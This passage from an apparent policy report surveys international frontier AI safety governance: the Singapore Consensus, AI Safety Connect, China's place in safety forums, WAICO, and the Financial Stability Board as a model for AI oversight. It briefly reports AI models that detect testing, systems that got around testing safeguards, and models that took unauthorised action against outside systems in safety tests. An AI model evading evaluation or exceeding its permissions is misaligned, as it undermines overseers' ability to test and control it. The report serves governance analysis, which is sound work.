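Rivals could agree on this because the document identifies work that gives nobody much of a competitive advantage. It compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. Its first example of a shared interest is defining risk thresholds carefully, a task that ministers had taken on in Seoul. But the document leaves out policy research, so the participants agreed that thresholds deserve study without deciding where to set them.

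Singapore held a second exchange on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) updates the earlier document with a fourth part on societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Its most urgent priorities also include models that anyone can download, which it places 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and models that can tell when someone is testing them. It also raises the concern that developers now use AI to supervise other AI, which makes the supervision harder for people to check.

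A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs for its task and making sure people can interrupt it. Some of the principles are ready to use, but methods for groups of agents working together are still at the research stage.

The research agenda acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. It can't supply those incentives, which is an important limit. Two years after the Seoul summit, the 2026 edition again lists agreed thresholds as a need in every area.

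Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed to both editions, as did people from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office. Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined the list of contributors in 2026. Nobody from the American institute appears on either list. All contributors spoke for themselves, so listing a company does not commit it to anything.

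All four founders of the dialogues were on the steering committee for the 2026 edition of the Consensus, so the two overlap, much as the Safety Report and the UN Panel do.

### Events beside the summits

The Brookings commentary *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) observes that events outside the official programme became more formal as the summits narrowed their focus. It names four that serve people working on AI ethics and safety, especially those left out of the main agenda. One of the four, AI Safety Connect, concentrates on frontier safety.

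AI Safety Connect began at the Paris summit in 2025 and now meets every six months, alternating between the AI summits and the UN General Assembly. In Paris, participants presented their safety work in hotels. A year later in New Delhi, AI Safety Connect had a full day of panels, private talks with industry and an address by the Dutch prime minister.

It held another session there on 20 February 2026, recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). OECD head Mathias Cormann said that "occasionally we should actually pause" to test systems and share information. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, illustrated the work needed to turn a scientific finding into a usable rule by describing the research her country needed before it could set safe distances behind the Airbus A380. Malaysia's minister spoke about a new AI safety network for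 Southeast Asia.

Senior officials were therefore willing to discuss frontier risk a short distance from a summit whose declaration omitted it. They could also speak more freely than at the summit because nobody had to negotiate a text.

The organisers have since made stronger demands. During the General Assembly in September 2026, they and two other groups published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The signatories asked governments to open negotiations immediately and to limit RSI until it can be done safely, using a common threshold that independent experts verify.

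A year earlier, also at the General Assembly, more than 300 prominent people had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. They had announced none by early December.

### Looking for traces

Khrushchev's letter is good evidence of influence because in it he took up a specific proposal from scientists. A similar passage in a later document is weaker evidence, since its writers may have found the idea elsewhere. The organisers of the AI dialogues have a strong incentive to publicise any success, but their account of the first four dialogues lists meetings with officials and no law, treaty or company policy that followed.

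The ministers' statement from Seoul, which came out two months after the Beijing dialogue, is the closest match in wording. Both mention help with weapons, deception and AI systems that copy themselves. But before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside testers had checked whether it could copy itself, so the ministers could have found that idea elsewhere.

The EU code of practice is linked more directly to the Venice statement, through Bengio. He signed the statement in September 2024 and then led one of the groups that drafted the code, which requires developers to justify a release to the regulator, much as the statement had proposed. But he had several other roles at the time, so it is impossible to tell which of his roles mattered, or whether the other drafters would have reached the same result without him.

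The American executive order of June 2026 resembles the London statement from seven weeks earlier. Both tie government access before release to a threshold for hacking ability, and both give trusted defenders a model early. The resemblance more likely comes from Mythos, which Anthropic had given to selected defenders before the scientists met, than from the statement influencing the order. The order makes the process voluntary, whereas the scientists wanted a legal agreement.

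The September call by European and other leaders for mandatory testing is a similar case. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) opens by referring to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards, and that summer's incidents are enough to explain the call. The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The Venice scientists had wanted emergency agreements, but no public evidence connects the channel to them.

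There is evidence that signing changed little at companies. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. His company joined the Seoul Commitments two months later, then missed the deadline for its safety framework.

Singapore's government has the best-documented connection, because it organised the research meetings. Its media and technology regulator supplied some of the writers and the secretariat for the 2026 edition. Ong Chen Hui, an executive at the regulator, had signed the Venice statement and contributed to both editions of the Consensus. Teo told the AI Safety Connect session in New Delhi that Singapore planned a second edition, and the exchange took place three months later. The government's support has produced research priorities rather than rules.

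In China, the scientists have had unusual access to officials. On 24 July 2025, during the Shanghai dialogue, the city's Communist Party secretary met Hinton and other experts and spoke of developing a robust governance framework, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). *Special Edition*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, reports that the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai then released an action plan with detailed safety proposals. The plan came out within days of the scientists' statement, so most of it had probably been drafted before the statement appeared.

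The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a slower kind of influence, tracing China's AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the Paris summit, to years of work by Chinese experts who had also taken part in international discussions of frontier risk. It cites the Bletchley summit and a 2023 statement on extinction risk rather than the dialogues, but several of the same people attended both summits and dialogues.

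## Where China can take part in frontier safety talks

Chinese scientists helped found the unofficial dialogues, but their government has less access to the official bodies that work on frontier AI. The AI summits included China from the start, but some of the forums that now continue their work do not. This matters because Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

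### From Bletchley to the newer forums

Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit despite fierce opposition. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), China sent a delegation of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology. It also signed the summit's declaration. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the commitments on the sidelines of the Paris summit.

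| Forum | China's access | Details |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Member | Endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations |
| Seoul Commitments | Member, through companies | Zhipu (now Z.ai), 01.AI and MiniMax |
| EU code | Absent | Open to Chinese developers, but none of those three has signed |
| The Network | Absent | Individual experts joined some meetings in 2024 |
| American pre-release reviews | Absent | The American institute studies Chinese models as a possible threat |
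| International AI Safety Report | Invited expert | China nominated an adviser |
| UN Panel | Invited expert | Two of the 40 members, who do not speak for their government |
| Global Dialogue | Member | Open to every UN state |
| Unofficial dialogues and Singapore meetings | Invited expert | Two of the four founders of the dialogues are Chinese |
| Incident channel with the United States | Member | Agreed in September 2026 |
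| World AI Cooperation Organization | Member | Founder and host |

China has good access to forums that produce reports, declarations or research priorities, but almost no access to those where governments test models together or ask a company to delay a release. Chinese experts can therefore help describe a danger, but they have no formal role in measuring it with foreign institutes.

The two Chinese members of the UN Panel are Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

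### Why China is outside the Network

When the Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, China had no national AI institute to send. DigiChina lists three explanations for China's absence that observers discussed in private. Bureaucratic friction may have stopped China from setting up an institute in time. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina couldn't settle the question, but thought the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason.

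ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* reports that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the two Chinese scientists who co-founded the unofficial dialogues, publicly urged China in July 2024 to create an AI safety institute and join the growing network of such institutes.

China's lack of an AI safety institute explains less of its absence from the Network now, because China launched a counterpart in February 2025 and the Network still has the same ten members. China's refusal to sign the Seoul plan for a network cannot be decisive either, since Kenya joined without having signed it. Politics is therefore the most likely obstacle, especially in the United States, which hosted the founding meeting and was the Network's first chair. Singer and colleagues describe American policymakers as sceptical of technical cooperation with China. The United States has also put the Beijing Academy of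 Artificial Intelligence, one of the institutions behind the Chinese counterpart, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. It is unclear whether China has asked to join the Network.

Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues warned that if the summits relied heavily on the Network, China and other outsiders might feel excluded and become less willing to take part, which would also weaken the summits' legitimacy. They proposed a core group of 15 countries, including China, and the EU to work on advanced AI. They also wanted the Network to look for ways to work with countries outside it.

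Two contributors to the memo, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, helped build the Chinese counterpart, so they had an interest in seeing it recognized. But their warning has become more relevant since January 2025, when a country outside the Network could still discuss frontier risk at the summits. The New Delhi declaration later left the subject out.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its public debut at a side event of the Paris summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced it as China's equivalent of the foreign AI institutes and said it had government support. It brings together eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

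CnAISDA bears only a limited resemblance to Britain's institute, which started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA in mid-2025, it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and it did not test models. Its main job was to represent China abroad, and its website was only in English. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* calls it a loose network without a secretariat and suggests that Beijing had not decided how to approach AI safety.

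Some of its members do test models, for everything from whether they give advice on dangerous chemicals to whether their answers include content the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image. Singer and colleagues found that the quality of these tests was sometimes unclear. The term "safety test" can also be ambiguous, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A foreign institute would need to ask what a Chinese safety test measures before relying on the result.

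CnAISDA's founding proposals were stronger on frontier risk than anything governments signed in Paris. The English text calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text includes early warning but does not mention thresholds. Both versions say the world should be able to curb the spread of dangerous models, an aim that is in tension with Chinese developers' practice of letting anyone download their models.

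The association was still active in July 2026, when it held a closed-door evening on frontier safety during the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. More than 70 people came, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, which all belong to the Network. They discussed how countries might recognise one another's safety standards, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Andrew Yao, who opened the meeting, listed misuse, loss of control during long tasks, and the erosion of people's own thinking as the main risks. These conversations are useful, but they cannot replace running the same test in two countries and comparing the logs.

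### What Chinese authorities have written about frontier risk

China's leaders have also begun to discuss severe risks. In April 2025, the Communist Party's Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official account of it called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

That July, WAIC issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a potential "international public good" that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. The plan is a political statement and does not commit developers to anything.

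The national AI safety governance framework is more detailed. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the first version in 2024 and has revised it every year. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in AI, those that come from using it, and wider effects on society, and lists technical and administrative responses to each.

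TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, includes preventing loss of control among its five principles. It states that AI has started to accelerate its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction could escape human prediction and control. A long appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents. But the section on principles also makes innovation the first priority, and the framework is guidance intended to build consensus, so a developer that ignores it does not automatically break a law.

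The 2025 version is weak on open-weight models. The Carnegie Endowment noted that it warns criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, but its only remedy is to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from these models. Carnegie found this unsatisfying, and assessment alone does little to stop criminals who already have the weights.

Other Chinese proposals would need foreign partners. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new standards group. At its first meeting, in March 2026, he suggested that countries find ways to recognise each other's test results, according to *AI Safety in China #26* by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The mismatched scores in the Network's first pilot showed how hard such recognition is even among allies.

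Experts at the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), proposed shared testing tools and international emergency rules for suspending risky experiments or stopping a model's deployment, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

It is unclear who in Beijing could agree to such rules. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* lists the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army among the bodies with a stake in frontier AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate its risks. It finds that responsibilities are scattered in the United States too. A foreign government that discovered a dangerous ability in a Chinese model might therefore struggle to find a Chinese official who could act on its warning.

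### What Chinese developers disclose

The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments have not published safety frameworks, and neither have some that did not sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight developers with the requirements of the EU code and listed a framework for each of the five Western companies, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

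Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments, organised by an industry alliance under the guidance of the industry ministry. At WAIC in July 2025, CnAISDA presented a slightly expanded version with more on frontier risk. DeepSeek was missing from this second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Singer and colleagues regard the domestic commitments as a sign that the Seoul idea can spread without foreign pressure. That is a fair reading, but outsiders have little published evidence to check whether companies keep their promises.

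The best Chinese disclosure came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which in July 2025 worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risks and published test results alongside it. This shows that working in China does not prevent a developer from writing such a document, so the commercial companies have less excuse for staying silent.

Chinese developers' safety practices may be improving faster than their safety documentation. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, limits on the use of Kimi models for cyberattacks, and a new safety department at ByteDance. A staged release is especially valuable for an open-weight model because the developer has to find any serious problem before it publishes the weights. But without a published framework, outsiders can't tell what test result would make the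 company stop the release partway through.

Concordia AI also runs its own tests of frontier models. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI is an independent Chinese group publishing unwelcome results about frontier AI, which CnAISDA does not do under its own name.

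### A quiet summit and a new organisation

China kept a low profile at the New Delhi summit. IAPS noted that the Chinese delegation was smaller than in Paris, gave fewer speeches and mostly repeated established positions. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke about global cooperation and the benefits of open-source AI. He promoted the upcoming conference in Shanghai but did not mention the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed the previous summer.

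The summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday, so the size of the delegation may not mean much. Still, the contrast with Shanghai five months later was striking. President Xi Jinping attended WAIC for the first time and announced WAICO's creation in his opening speech. He described it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

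Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that eight more joined soon afterwards. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no EU country. Kenya is the only country in both WAICO and the Network.

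WAICO's council will make decisions, and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. Any state may join, and the council can admit others as observers. The agreement's stated aim is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The three priorities are to build members' AI skills, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work. None involves testing frontier models. The conference produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development and the other on ethical governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

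SESEC traces WAICO to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023, a year before the Network first met. WAICO is therefore probably not a reply to China's exclusion from the Network. Its role is also different from the Network's. SESEC compares it to the OECD's partnership on AI and to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme for building infrastructure abroad, and asks whether WAICO's members will end up adopting Chinese standards by default.

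The organisation is not yet fully running. The agreement had 38 founding members by November 2026, when China became the first to ratify it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The council could later set up a working group on frontier safety, where China could discuss the subject with dozens of governments, but not with the United States, Britain or most of the other countries that test frontier models.

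### Whether the Network should let China in

Supporters of the present arrangement have a serious argument about secrecy, because a realistic test for dangerous abilities can also serve as a guide to misuse. Singer and colleagues report American concern that technical cooperation could accidentally improve Chinese capabilities with military uses. One of CnAISDA's eight members, a research centre under the industry ministry, also provides services to the military industry. Allies would probably also speak less openly in front of a rival, and an institute that had just found a way past an American model's safeguards would be unwise to describe it to the whole group.

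This argument applies to only part of the Network's work. Its joint tests used mostly downloadable models and many public questions, and anyone can read its guide to good practice. Chinese institutes could help improve that work without seeing anything dangerous. The Network could use the Canadian institute's advice on what evaluators should withhold to decide what to share with them.

The main argument for including China concerns open-weight models, which no government can recall after release. If the next dangerous one comes from a Chinese company, a network of American allies will have no agreed way to warn its developer.

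Chinese developers reply that openness also helps defenders, because security teams can inspect the models, modify them and use them for protection, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) explains. When CnAISDA launched, Fu Ying made a similar case against Yoshua Bengio, conceding that open models may be easier to misuse but arguing that more people can find their faults. Both points are true, but neither helps when people find a fault after release and cannot remove it from copies already in use. The Fudan University commentary accepts that open models need stronger institutional safeguards.

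Foreign institutes can test an open-weight model without Beijing's permission once it is public, but they lack access before release, when a bad result could still change the developer's plans. Bringing China into the Network would not necessarily give them that access, a difficulty that advocates of Chinese membership sometimes overlook. Membership does not guarantee it even among allies, and CnAISDA could not promise it because it has no evident power over Chinese developers.

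Inviting Chinese institutes to observe the Network's work on test methods looks more useful than either full membership or continued exclusion. Allies could keep weapons-related tests and newly discovered weaknesses to themselves. Singapore has already collaborated with the Beijing Academy on adversarial testing, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations. Some American officials would object that better test methods also help Chinese developers build better models. That is a real drawback, but the same methods would help those developers find dangerous abilities before publishing weights that the rest of the world will download.

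## How the G20 handed its work to the Financial Stability Board, and whether AI could follow

China and the United States already belong to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a technical body that coordinates financial regulation. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created it in 2009 to continue the reforms they had begun during the financial crisis. They gave the detailed work to officials but kept asking for reports on it. Several organisations have since proposed a similar body for AI.

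### From a forum to a board

The FSB grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 set up in February 1999, after financial crises in Asia and Russia. Hans Tietmeyer, the president of Germany's central bank, had recommended the Forum to bring together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and the international bodies that write financial standards. It had a small secretariat in Basel. China, India and Brazil were not members.

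The crisis of 2008 spread well beyond the Forum's members. G20 leaders held their first meeting in Washington on 14 and 15 November 2008, where they called on the Forum to admit emerging economies urgently and adopted an action plan whose first deadline was the end of March 2009. In March, the Forum invited the remaining G20 countries to join. The leaders replaced the Forum with the FSB at their London summit on 2 April, and endorsed its charter in Pittsburgh in September.

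The change took ten months, partly because the Forum already had staff, members and working relations with the standard-setters. The charter added obligations for members, who promised to implement international standards and, as the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* explains, must undergo reviews by other members. But no country gave up any legal power. The Financial Stability Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) repeats the rule that the body's decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations.

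### How a request becomes a rule

The G20 and the FSB settled into a routine with five steps:

1. Leaders agree on a problem at a summit and ask for a standard, often with a deadline.
2. The FSB writes the standard or leaves it to a specialist body, such as the Basel Committee, in which central banks and bank supervisors set rules for bank capital. FSB members approve their own standards by consensus, and the G20 endorses the main ones.
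3. Each member puts the standard into its own laws or regulations.
4. Other members check the result. Some peer reviews compare all members on one subject, and others examine a single country. The Basel Committee runs separate checks on bank rules, and the IMF and World Bank assess whole financial systems.
5. The FSB's chair reports to G20 ministers and leaders before they meet.

The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Leaders* (2025), sent before the Johannesburg summit, is a recent example of the last step. In it, Andrew Bailey, the board's chair and the governor of the Bank of England, drew attention to slow progress on cross-border payments.

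Reviewers' findings can also lead to a new standard. The FSB found that funds that investors can leave at short notice had barely changed their design after its early recommendations, so it issued revised recommendations in December 2023.

### Extra protection against the failure of large banks

One reform that went through every step concerns the largest banks. In the financial crisis, governments spent large amounts of public money rescuing banks whose collapse would have damaged whole economies. A bank that expects a rescue also has less reason to be careful. At the Pittsburgh summit in 2009, G20 leaders asked the FSB for ways to let such a bank fail with less disruption.

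The Basel Committee devised a score based on a bank's size, complexity, cross-border business, links to other financial firms and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2011, G20 leaders endorsed the FSB's wider package at their Cannes summit, and the FSB published a first list of 29 banks, which it has updated every year since. Each bank had to hold capital from shareholders worth 1% to 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets, on top of the ordinary minimum. Risk-weighted assets count a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. Banks built up the extra capital between 2016 and 2019.

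Shareholders' capital can run out when a bank collapses, so in 2013 leaders asked whether these banks needed more protection. The FSB completed a second standard in November 2015. It requires the banks to raise part of their funding from debt that authorities can write off or turn into shares, so that investors bear losses before taxpayers do. Together with capital, this funding had to reach 16% of risk-weighted assets in 2019 and 18% in 2022.

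Every FSB member that is home to one of these banks, or hosts a large part of its business, has adopted the second standard, except Brazil. In 2023 the FSB estimated that all the banks subject to the final minimum had met it. A 2021 FSB evaluation found that the reforms for large banks made them more resilient and brought net benefits to society, although the FSB was judging its own work.

The framework faced a harder test in March 2023, when Credit Suisse failed. The Swiss authorities had a plan for winding up the bank but instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with public support. The FSB concluded that its framework was credible and that the extra loss-absorbing funds and advance planning had limited the damage. That is plausible, but the authorities were reluctant to carry out the plan, which suggests that they did not fully trust it.

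The second standard came six years after the Pittsburgh request, and the banks needed another seven years to meet the final minimum. Frontier AI models improve within months, so a body that copied this timetable would finish its rules after the models they covered had gone out of use.

### Where the follow-through weakened

In 2025 the South African G20 presidency asked the FSB to review 15 years of reforms. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, led the review. Its interim findings and Bailey's letters show large differences between reforms.

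| Reform | Agreed | Progress by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trading of derivatives outside exchanges | 2009 | In place where most trading happens; few new adopters in recent years |
| Loss-absorbing funds for the largest banks | 2015 | Banks subject to the final minimum met it |
| Final part of Basel III, the post-crisis bank rules | 2017, due January 2023 | Not in force in the United Kingdom or the United States |
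| Cross-border payments | 2020 | Will miss the 2027 targets |
| Money market funds | 2021 | Uneven; seven members had new or revised tools by early 2024 |
| Crypto-assets | 2023 | Few members have final rules for global stablecoins |

Quarles found that members had implemented the reforms agreed soon after the crisis better than later ones. He suggested that the memory of the crisis had motivated them, and that the pandemic later diverted regulators from this work. Governments have also had less time to carry out the newer reforms, which makes the difference look larger than it is.

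The final Basel III rules are better evidence because their deadline has passed. Britain and the United States, two of the world's most important financial centres, were among those that missed it. Britain plans to apply the rules from 2027. American regulators proposed a version in 2023, but it met strong opposition, especially from banks, and by September 2025 they had announced no new timetable. The FSB expects nearly twenty years to pass between the start of Basel III and its full implementation.

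Fading interest among leaders can explain only part of this. The G20 mentioned Basel III 27 times in its communiqués between 2009 and 2024, welcoming progress and urging members to finish implementing it. These repeated requests were evidently not enough to overcome opposition at home.

The FSB's chairs still think that G20 leaders matter. Klaas Knot, then its chair, wrote to them that rapid progress "can only be realised with your political support" (Financial Stability Board, 2024). The next year his successor, Bailey, wrote to finance ministers about rising concern that the impetus for reform was weakening (Financial Stability Board, 2025). He announced that the FSB would shift from writing policies to monitoring and supporting their implementation.

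The FSB's monitoring also has gaps. The FSB has a method for assessing whether a country fully complies with its standard on closing failing banks, but nobody had completed such an assessment by the time of Quarles's interim report. To judge whether a bank could fail safely, the FSB relies on questionnaires that the bank's home authority fills in, and their quality varies. So even an established system with experienced regulators depends heavily on what members report about themselves.

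The Financial Stability Board (FSB) finished a follow-up review in October 2026. According to Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026), the review assesses how much the design of the FSB's policies helps members carry them out. A month later, in *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026), the FSB was still asking national authorities and companies to do more on payments.

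### How far AI resembles finance in 2009

The FSB grew out of the financial collapse of late 2008, which all G20 governments faced and none could contain alone. AI has produced warnings but no comparable loss. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, lists safety tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI institute in which models took unauthorised action against outside systems. These incidents alarmed officials but did not damage every large economy at once.

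By this comparison, AI governance is closer to where financial governance stood in 1999 than in 2009. The old Forum's nearest counterpart is the Network of AI institutes, which is also a small group of officials without China. The Forum was useful in 2009 because leaders could enlarge it quickly, so a modest technical group may be worth maintaining even if it achieves little before a crisis.

The FSB also had national regulators to build on. Banks need a licence, and supervisors can inspect them, demand more capital or close them. An international standard has force because these supervisors can apply it at home. Few governments outside the EU and the United States have similar powers over AI developers. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reports that many countries still lack rules for deploying advanced models. An AI board founded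 today could agree on a standard that most of its members had no legal power to apply.

Regulators in 2009 already had a common measure of bank safety. Since 1988 the Basel Committee had used the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, with a minimum of 8%. The ratio did not prevent the crisis, and large banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models to estimate risk. The final Basel III rules limit that reduction. AI companies have even more freedom, since they choose their own danger thresholds and often their own tests.

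The history of the capital ratio is still encouraging because supervisors started with a crude number and improved it. AI institutes would first have to agree on a number and, as the Network's pilot showed, on how to measure it.

G20 leaders also kept the subject on their agenda. They meet every year, and the FSB's chair writes to them whether or not the news is good. Nobody had a similar duty to report after the Seoul AI summit, so no official had to explain in Paris why the ministers' proposals for thresholds were missing. A yearly letter on unfinished promises would be one of the easiest parts of the FSB model to copy, since it needs only a small secretariat and a host willing to put it on the agenda.

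The last condition is membership. China and the United States both belong to the FSB, although Russia has agreed not to take part for now. The failure of a large bank hurts both China and the United States, and neither gains a military advantage from weak bank rules. In AI, each government worries that slowing its own developers would help the other. An AI board would therefore need both countries as members, and each would also have to believe that the other was keeping to the standard.

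The rules for large banks succeeded partly because they covered only about 30 companies. There are fewer frontier AI developers than that, so AI may be easier in this respect. For each of these banks, the home authority and its main foreign counterparts form a crisis management group, which plans for a failure and agrees on how to share information. Quarles rated these groups among the better-implemented reforms. American, European and British officials could form one for OpenAI, for example, without waiting for a global board, and decide in advance whom to call if a model broke into systems in several countries.

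A common form for reporting incidents would help such a group. *Strengthening global financial resilience* (Bailey, 2025) describes the FSB's Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, which is meant to reduce differences in how financial firms report cyber incidents. AI developers could use a similar format, because the EU and California already have different reporting rules for them.

### Proposals for an FSB for AI

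Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called for a Geotechnology Stability Board in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. Eurasia Group's longer version of the proposal describes a body of technical experts that would work with national regulators and standard-setters to protect geopolitical stability from rapid changes caused by AI and to respond to disruptions. A separate scientific body would supply the facts, as the UN Panel now tries to do.

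The mandate is much broader than the FSB's. Regulators can specify fairly precisely what a bank must hold to survive a loss, but "geopolitical stability" could cover anything from cyberattacks to elections. A board with a mandate that broad would have trouble writing a standard that members could adopt and reviewers could check. Limiting the mandate to frontier models would make the comparison with finance more useful.

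The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposes a forum called FAIRR under the G20. SCSP thinks a more binding arrangement is unachievable, partly because of scepticism about international institutions. FAIRR would instead use soft law, meaning standards without legal force that national regulators can adopt. SCSP wants FAIRR's members to make up a large enough share of the world economy that countries outside the forum would also have reason to follow its standards. The forum would include companies, academics and civil society alongside officials.

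That last feature departs from the FSB, whose members are public authorities and international bodies. There is a case for including AI companies, because they have knowledge that governments lack. But developers already set their own thresholds, and a forum meant to fix that weakness could reproduce it by giving them a say over the common standard. It would be safer to consult them and leave the decision to governments.

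Microsoft also includes the FSB in a book of possible models for AI governance, along with the bodies that oversee civil aviation, nuclear energy and climate science.

Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in *International Affairs* in 2024 that competition between states and the poor functioning of existing institutions make it hard to create a central AI body. They preferred to strengthen and coordinate existing institutions. Their argument was about new AI bodies in general, but it applies fairly strongly to an AI version of the Financial Stability Board, because the American government has rejected global governance of AI outright.

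Supporters can answer that the FSB itself coordinates existing institutions and leaves its members' legal powers intact. This arrangement makes an AI version easier for Washington to accept but limits what it could achieve. The United States belongs to the FSB, had a leading part in creating it and still missed the Basel III deadline without penalty. An AI board with the same rules could expose a government that broke a promise but could not force it to act.

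Representation is another difficulty. The FSB brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 others through regional groups. Many developing countries have only just gained a say in AI governance through the UN, and they would have reason to object if the important decisions moved to a smaller body.

### The FSB's own warning about frontier AI

The FSB has meanwhile taken up AI, starting with its use by banks and other firms. In November 2024 it warned that many firms might come to depend on the same few suppliers, and that AI systems might make markets move together. A year later it found that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms used AI.

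In August 2026, Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors before they met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. In the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Financial Stability Board, 2026), he called on governments to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of frontier models "as a priority" and "on a global basis". He reasoned that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

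Bailey's most immediate concern was cyberattacks. Frontier AI could make them faster, larger and cheaper, and a successful attack might destroy confidence in the financial system. He asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for several companies to fail at once, or for a service they all share to fail. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), he also wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning from empty machines.

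Bailey raised a severe frontier AI risk with G20 governments, including those of China and the United States, six months after the New Delhi declaration left the subject out. Finance ministers can usually get a prime minister's attention, but they do not normally decide when an AI company may release a model. Bailey did not address his letter to the heads of government, who could tell other ministries to act.

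When it announced the letter, the FSB promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". It did not define a safe release or propose who should check one. That caution is reasonable, because bank regulators know how to keep a payment system running after an attack but have no special ability to judge whether a model might escape human control.

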